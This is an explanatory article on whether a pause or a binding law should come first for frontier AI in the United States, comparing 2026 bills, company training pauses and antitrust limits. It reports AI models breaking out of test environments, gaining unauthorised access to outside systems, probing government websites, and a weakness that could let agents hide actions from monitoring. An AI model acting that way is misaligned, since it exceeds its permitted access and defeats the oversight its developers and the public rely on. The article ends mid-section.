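# Pause or Charter First: Whether Binding Law Should Precede or Replace a Moratorium on Advanced AI

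## What do a pause and a charter each mean here?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do most of that work. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want a pause, or moratorium, which would temporarily halt this work so that lawmakers can write good rules before the next models arrive. Others want the legislature to pass a charter first, meaning a binding law that sets the standing rules, duties, powers and penalties for advanced AI development. Some of them would then allow a pause under that law, and some would do without one.

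The debate over whether a pause or a charter should come first is mostly American, and it sharpened during 2026 as the technology advanced. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Two years earlier, most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making images.

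### Where the frontier begins

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text and other data through thousands of specialised chips while an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes. A developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do, which makes it convenient for setting a legal limit, called a compute threshold. S. 2938, a Senate bill that the website Congress Docket reproduces, defines AI as "advanced" if its training takes more than 10^26 calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

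Drafters have also set limits by naming an existing model and forbidding anything stronger, or by regulating data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took the second approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that covers, among other sites, those above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

All of these limits become less effective over time. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarizing a 2023 debate among people who worry about AI risk, points out that training methods grow more efficient every year, so the same number of calculations produces a stronger model later on. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in that debate, expected companies to use technicalities to get around the rules, for instance by building a model that has fewer parameters than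 the forbidden one but uses them better.

### How the question arose

The modern dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause on shared, independently audited safety protocols while policymakers worked on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters and liability for harm. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium." They also wanted the pause to be verifiable, though Fortune (2023) noted that they had not explained how.

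The six months went by without a pause. "No new laws have passed," said the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the signatories, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the same piece that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." By then the institute was asking for registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences for deployment. A charter would contain these measures, and the episode can fairly be read as an early lesson that a request for a pause achieves little without laws to back it.

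Three years later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also got into four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations from test environments run by outside parties, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a test was misconfigured. Because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, rules that applied only to the release of finished models would probably have missed it.

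In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto bills. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes him promising to become "Mr. Veto", then adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals." Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour. Neither a pause nor a charter is likely to become law in the next two years without Trump's consent or a large Republican revolt.

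### Four choices that define a pause

People have used "pause" for proposals with little in common. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and thought many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters meant. Four choices define a proposal: what stops, who must stop, for how long, and what ends the pause.

A pause may stop the training of models above a threshold, the release of new models, or the construction of data centres. The signatories of 2023 asked for a halt only to training and expressly exempted the rest of AI development. People would usually keep the tools they already have under a pause. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told reporters when he and Sanders presented a bill for a pause in September 2026.

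A pause can apply to one willing company, every developer in a country, or every developer in the world. The open letter was addressed to "all key actors", a phrase that left open what would happen if one of them refused.

A fixed term of six months settles both how long a pause lasts and what ends it, without anyone's judgment. Most later proposals have no fixed term and rely on a lifting condition, an event or finding that ends the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. The Senate bill on data centres would keep its moratorium until Congress passes further laws on subjects that the bill lists, including one that expressly ends the moratorium. The institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition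 until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in." The public record would show whether Congress has passed an act, but somebody would have to declare whether scientists have reached a consensus, and the statement names no one to do it.

A pause differs from a ban in that it is meant to end. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported a post in which Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, broadly AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. But if nobody can meet the condition for lifting a pause, it works as a ban.

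### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten sorts pauses by their timing and purpose. A simple pause starts now and lasts a set period, as in the open letter. Many participants in the debate had signed that letter, yet the organisers could find nobody to argue for its request. Most people thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. If it did delay them, chips would keep improving, and companies would use the accumulated gain, known as overhang, all at once when the pause ended. Developers who ignored the pause would also catch up with those who obeyed it, who would tend to be more careful. The pause would still have a real but modest benefit, because it would give some extra months for research into controlling AI and for political preparation.

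A surgical pause halts development just before anyone builds a dangerous system, when a halt does the most good. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so extra time helps them more late in development than early on. The length of the pause depends on the lead over less careful rivals. Alexander imagines the West close to building dangerous AI with China two years behind, and concludes that the pause should last just under two years. A single leading company could in theory do this by using its lead for safety work. The risk is that nobody will recognise when dangerous AI is close or know how large the lead is.

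A regulatory pause lasts until the government is ready. Manheim's version involved a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. It would quickly approve small models and trivial re-uses of existing ones, and would test frontier models for abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves. Development would resume under its supervision. Alexander expects such regulators to err heavily on the side of caution, which he considers tolerable if the danger is catastrophic. But the arrangement would fail if an AI could deceive its examiners or do damage during testing, and people who expect such systems tend to favour a total stop.

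Of these, the regulatory pause bears most directly on whether a pause or a charter should come first, because it ends with a body of rules in place. If a surgical pause is to stop more than one company, someone needs the authority to say when, and a charter is one way to grant it.

### The law and the licence

A charter, in the sense of a governing law, consists mostly of definitions, institutions and duties. For example, a section-by-section summary published by Rep. Trahan's office shows that the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act opens by defining terms such as "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "critical safety incident". The draft then formally establishes a Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Department of Commerce. A charter may also include a suspension power, the authority to stop one model or one company when a stated danger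 appears. Such a suspension is much narrower than a pause because everyone else carries on.

"Charter" has a second meaning in the current debate. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open its systems, staff and facilities to regulators. This is an operating charter, a licence that a company must hold to do business, as a national bank must, and could lose if it broke the rules. A regulator would grant or withdraw operating charters company by company, whereas Congress would pass the governing law once. That law need not provide for operating charters.

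### The possible orders

Some people want a pause until a charter exists. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that modelled its campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, calls for a halt to all frontier development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP he believes a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write high-quality legislation. The regulatory pause is this kind of pause.

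Others would pass the charter first and specify in advance what would trigger a halt. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, comes close to this. According to Scripps News, it would require independent audits and allow the government to intervene when a model poses catastrophic risk.

A charter can also replace a pause. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might last far longer than its planners intended. He opposed most versions of a pause but was willing to consider a licensing system. Licences can slow or block particular projects without stopping the whole industry.

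A single act can also contain both a pause and a charter, as the Sanders and Casar bill would. Congress would set the prohibitions and penalties and create the new department at the outset, and the pause would stay in force while the department wrote the detailed requirements. Those requirements would be delegated rules, which an agency writes under powers from the legislature, and they would determine most of what a developer had to do.

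Finally, some people think neither is needed. Trump, who regards the industry as critical to global competition, has encouraged "self-policing", and in September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that rests largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that his resistance to oversight puts him at odds with some of the industry's own leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. This position is different from opposing only a pause. Belrose's main worries were that research would move to countries that had not paused, and that enforcement would get harder as chips became cheaper. These are much stronger objections to a halt than to, say, a duty to report accidents.

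### A short law or a long one

A single company can pause on its own, but a pause that binds every developer normally needs legislation, as a charter does, because a voluntary halt binds only those who agree to it. Existing federal measures do not bind the rest. Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary. Participants in the 2023 debate agreed on little else, but they largely accepted that a successful pause would need governments to ban frontier models, monitor high-performance chips at home and restrict their export to countries outside the agreement.

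To do all this, a government needs legal authority, which in the United States usually means a statute. Even a brief statute has to define frontier AI and specify who enforces the halt and what ends it. The data-centre bill is short, but it defines its target in technical terms, requires quarterly public reports, and empowers the Secretary of Energy to issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. Congress would have to pass a second law to end the bill's moratorium.

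The choice is often between a short law and a long one. A short law has the advantage of leaving fewer points to settle before the vote, but both need the same majorities and the president's signature.

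## What do the current bills put first?

Senator Sanders's bill on data centres is a few pages long and would stop construction on the day it became law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, runs to 269 pages (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026) and would let development continue under supervision. Other proposals from 2026 would pause frontier work while a new department writes rules, license every AI company, or let the authorities stop a single dangerous model. Some of these texts are drafts or outlines rather than bills, so their details may change before a vote.

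### A pause that ends when a department is ready

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause a much wider class of systems.

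The pause would cover advanced systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 in S. 2938, so the pause would cover some models that S. 2938 would not.

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and the sponsors changed its wording between announcing the bill and introducing it. This probably explains why press reports disagree about the definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covered any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Stan reports that the bill as introduced covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that equals skilled people at programming, law and medicine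 but is poor at most other work might have fallen under the September summary, but would probably escape the bill's definition.

Such a model could still be illegal, because the bill also counts a system as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example. A system might be able to do that without being better than people at most things.

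Casar said in the release that the bill would also immediately halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. On a press call covered in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he called the second "recursive self-improvement" and said the bill targets it. Stan's account of the section-by-section summary is milder, listing a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The difference matters to the companies because a warning sign might lead only to an inspection, while a prohibition would stop the work.

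The pause would begin at once. Stan reports that it would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In their release, the sponsors described the regulator more loosely as "up and running". That wording could shorten the pause considerably, since government agencies often operate for years with vacant posts.

Before the pause could end, the president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate vote on the nominee, Congress provide the money, and the department hire its staff and write the rules. Any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who disliked the pause might instead try to end it early by having the department issue minimal rules.

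After the pause, a company would need an operating charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and each advanced model would need approval before deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including testing, when the summer's break-ins occurred. Sanders and Casar had those break-ins in mind when they announced the bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had reached the internet. In addition to the pause and the licence, the bill contains a suspension power. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

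Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no tie to a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. Recklessness in criminal law broadly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. In their summary, Sanders and Casar themselves compare the penalties to those for unauthorised nuclear weapons, although Landes advises readers to attribute that comparison to press coverage.

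Sanders's office presented the pause as a way of holding companies to their promises. It cited 2025 statements in which Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Under these commitments, each company would judge for itself whether its safeguards had fallen behind. The bill would instead stop every company at a fixed amount of computation, even one with good safeguards.

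Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that calls for a pause were also coming from industry and government by the time the bill appeared. The Los Angeles Times reports that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill itself, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

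In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump refused to "stifle growth", which suggests he would oppose a pause. He also said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," but that remark is weaker evidence of his views on the ban. Common Dreams reports that he was telling his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence", and he seemed unaware that the word had a technical meaning.

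Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the midterms, according to Landes. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the sponsors said in September that the bill should be a top priority if that happened. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded to the election result by calling for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes points out that these are separate requests. The pause would end once the review framework was in place, but only another act of Congress could undo the ban. A Congress that found the ban too drastic could pass the pause and the department without it.

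### A pause that ends with another law

Sanders had already introduced a bill for a different kind of halt, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), on 25 March 2026. He had proposed it jointly with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including work already under way.

The U.S. Senate bill defines the sites it covers broadly. It includes any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also includes any site above 20 megawatts with the specified power supply or cooling, whatever its computers are for. A large scientific supercomputer could therefore fall under the moratorium even if nobody trained AI on it.

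However, the bill would not stop anyone from training a model. A company with enough data centres already running could keep training new models until it ran short of chips or power. How soon that happened would depend partly on whether "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with better ones, which the bill leaves open. If it does, existing sites would fall steadily behind, but otherwise a company could increase its computing power for years without any new construction.

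The bill lists what the legislation that ends the moratorium must ensure:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs and to spread the companies' wealth among the public.
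- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of these laws must expressly end the moratorium, which avoids an argument about whether a law really does "ensure" that, say, AI displaces nobody. Congress would settle the matter by declaring the moratorium over. The requirement also shows how little the list could bind anyone, since one Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing its laws. A future majority could repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting any of the conditions. The list is best read as a bargaining position. Anyone who wanted to build data centres again would need Congress to pass a law, and supporters of the conditions could withhold their votes until they got something in return.

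That bargain would be hard to strike. A charter limited to frontier safety would not meet the conditions, since Congress would also have to deal with employment, energy prices and labour standards. Legislation on each of those subjects has its own opponents, and the moratorium would remain in place while they argued.

The bill's enforcement provisions are weak. Besides issuing subpoenas and conducting inspections, the Secretary of Energy could demand written answers and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fine or prison term. A builder who ignored it would risk difficulty getting later permits and, presumably, a court order to stop. By contrast, the bill that Sanders introduced six months later includes a prison term of 20 years.

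S. 4214 is stricter about exports. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Few countries, if any, have laws that cover the whole list, so this might amount to an almost worldwide embargo. The bill sets no end date for the embargo, so it would continue after the domestic moratorium ended. The bill's findings quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to slow down or pause if others did the same. The export rule seems designed to press other countries to slow down or pause too.

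The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It had no cosponsors and had gone no further when Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) was last updated, on 21 April. Like the superintelligence bill, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Restrictions on data centres have done better in local politics. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures in the November elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. But the voters' main worries were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The results suggest support for Sanders's conditions on energy costs and local consent, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people want AI research to stop.

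### A licence for every AI company

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would put licensing first. On 1 October 2026, she announced a policy framework for a National AI Charter Act. According to *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), its central requirement is that every AI company hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Unless Congress defined "AI company" to exclude small firms, they would need a charter just as OpenAI would.

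The framework borrows from national bank charters, which bring continuous supervision and rules that separate banking from other kinds of business, and from the rigorous tests the government requires before nuclear materials and dangerous weapons are released. An AI company would need permission to operate, and its models would have to go through federal testing before the public could use them.

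This design does not require the whole industry to stop at once, but its effect depends heavily on how the act would treat existing companies. Swenson describes the charter terms as a condition for entering the industry and for remaining in it, so today's developers would need charters too. If they could keep working while the government considered their applications, the licence would replace a pause. If they needed a charter before doing anything more, the country's AI companies would have to stop work until the government issued the first ones. That would be a wider pause than the one Sanders and Casar propose, which affects only advanced systems. New licensing laws usually give existing businesses time to apply, and Congress would probably do so here, but current models and training runs would remain outside the new controls during that grace period.

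The charter goes well beyond safety. Jayapal would separate AI companies from the large technology companies and ban what she calls predatory commercial surveillance, so that developers could not train models on data gathered by tracking people online. Google and Meta, which build frontier models in-house, would presumably have to spin off that work. She would also recover some of the profits that the large technology companies have made from personal data and pay them out to all Americans.

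Jayapal has a political reason for putting so much into one act. She argues that when legislators treat privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and market power as separate subjects, lobbyists can divide the people who care about them and stall each bill in turn. A single charter would keep the coalition together, but it would also unite the opposition. A legislator who wanted safety tests for frontier models but didn't want to break up Google would have to vote for both or neither. A narrower act looks more likely to get the first binding safety rules into force.

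A company that refused the terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down. Jayapal's office argues that fines neither repair the damage from AI nor deter companies from repeating it. Breaking other laws would also breach the charter, so a company could have to shut down over an offence for which it might now pay a settlement.

### Supervised development, with a power to stop

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment in June 2026. The draft would require frontier developers to file reports and submit to third-party audits, and it would legally protect employees who report dangers. Samp and colleagues write that developers who failed in key obligations could face civil penalties, typically fines. The largest AI companies may be able to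 treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but they could not treat a lost licence or a prison sentence that way.

Obernolte and Trahan's measures put the charter first and include no general pause. Developers would keep training models, and the government would learn more about what they were doing. That would help if a company were careless and wanted to hide it, but it would help less with a danger that nobody, including the auditors, had recognised.

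Under the FRONTIER Act, which comes from the same two representatives, the government would have to find that a particular model posed catastrophic risk before anything stopped. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop work above the threshold first, and the government's findings would come later.

Anthropic's draft for an AEGIS Act would require a court order for a suspension. Its threshold is harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are a more definite standard for a judge to apply than the word "catastrophic", and a judge may protect a company from an official who acts rashly or for political reasons. But requiring a court order would delay a suspension, because the government would have to assemble evidence and persuade the court while the model might still be running. The AI Kill Switch Act also relies on a suspension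 power.

Oversight has more bipartisan support than a pause. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. Sanders had cited similar incidents to argue for a halt.

### What would happen to state law

For three years, the Great American draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Development means whatever a developer does or directs before deployment, according to PRINTING United Alliance's *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), a trade association's guide for printing businesses. A state could not order its own pause on training during those years, but it could still regulate finished models. Laws that apply to businesses generally, such as the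 privacy acts of California and Virginia, would stay in force. The provision is in effect a moratorium on state legislation, with a fixed term that neither of Sanders's pauses has.

This kind of preemption would matter most if the federal duties turned out to be weak, because states could not make up for them with their own rules at the training stage.

Jayapal would leave federal, state and local laws as they are and add the charter on top. S. 4214 has no clause on state law, and Sanders and Casar do not mention preemption in the one-page summary of their superintelligence bill. When Congress does not address preemption, courts usually let a state law stand unless it conflicts with federal law or Congress has plainly taken over the whole field. A state could therefore probably keep its own restrictions on data centres after the federal moratorium ended.

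The table compares the proposals by what they would stop and who would have the power to stop it.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who decides | What ends or triggers the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, permanently; development of systems at or above 10^25 operations, for a time | Congress imposes the pause; a new department writes the rules that end it | Pause ends when the department has its staff and has set rules | Introduced 23 September 2026; in committee after the midterms |
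| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Congress | Ends with further laws on safety, work and energy, one of which expressly lifts it | Introduced 25 March 2026; in committee in April |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Any AI company without a charter; release of untested models | Federal government, company by company | A company must obtain a charter and keep to its terms | Policy framework, 1 October 2026 |
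| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | No general halt; developers face audits and reporting duties | Federal government, with outside auditors | Not applicable | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | No general halt; possible intervention against one model | Federal government | Triggered by catastrophic risk | House proposal |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic) | No general halt; possible suspension | A court | Triggered by harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Company draft |

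## How quickly can a pause or a law take effect?

All of these proposals would need an act of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their own work in 2026 without one, and the Commerce Department used an existing power to force two Anthropic models offline. Both routes were far quicker than legislation but narrower, and each stop lasted only as long as the company or the department chose.

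### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards success. Six days after the hold ended, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

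The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) dates the incident to 20 September. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted 11 days at most. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause instead to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed government websites.

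OpenAI spent the time on its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on. It also cut its frontier training off from the live internet, so models now practise on simulated sites and stored copies of web pages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that such a change would be worth the trouble for one company acting alone, and thought it would practically require moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI had made the change by the time training resumed, which suggests that a company can make changes in days that outsiders expect to be very hard, at least just after a frightening accident.

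The public had little way to follow this. OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it did not announce until 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

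OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The paper describes the training pauses as internal, so customers presumably kept the products they already had.

### What Anthropic delayed

In February 2026, before it had done most of its slowing down, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. The change was part of a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safety conditions for its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported the change. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

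Even so, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise scathing about him, quotes the remark. In August, after Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

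On 30 November, Amodei announced a further delay, to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to his essay, excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who copied them would have the model. Alignment means getting an AI to behave as its developers intend. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

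News reports and blogs variously called Anthropic's postponement of its next training run a delay, a pause and a halt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, uses Amodei's word, "delay", while the headline of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes Anthropic as halting its next model. "Delay" is the right word because the training run had not begun and, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), smaller-scale research and development continued. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse, and "pause" is a better word for that measure. The hold is also recent, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

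Anthropic probably did delay some of its work. The best evidence is its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches, which cites the prospectus, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the security work is finished. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway. The prospectus does not settle how far the delay set the company back.

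Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Those transfers may slow the company for longer than six weeks. But Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic's rivals kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

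Anthropic's conduct over the year suggests that a company's promises don't reliably predict what it will do. In February it dropped a pledge to pause, and in November it delayed training though no pledge required it to.

### The speed limit that Amodei wants

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mostly proposes legislation, and the delay is a small part of it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wants the law to slow development instead.

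The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Once a company had trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next one. An agency could extend the wait. During the wait, researchers could study the new model and the company could use it for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, which can be hard to tell apart from other research.

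Amodei would also let the authorities block training or release when a model passed a set capability level without matching safeguards. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to a limit on computing power but gives no figures for the levels. An agency would have to work them out. He considers self-regulation inadequate because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

OpenAI called for common limits on the same day. It proposed that developers show they can reliably monitor a model before building a more powerful one, and it included perplexity among the measures for setting thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. A company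 that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, which gives it good reason to keep its next pause short.

### Can the companies pause together?

An agreement among the companies to pause would spread the cost, but it would be risky under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits. A promise among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train new models could look like such a deal.

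Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of it. A narrow agreement on a safety test might well survive, since courts have long accepted many kinds of industry standard, but a general halt would be much harder to defend.

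In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law allows a company to pause by itself and hope that others follow, and competitors to lobby Congress together for a rule that binds them all. If Congress required every developer to wait, they would not need an agreement with each other. Companies that want a joint pause therefore have a reason to ask for legislation first.

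### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

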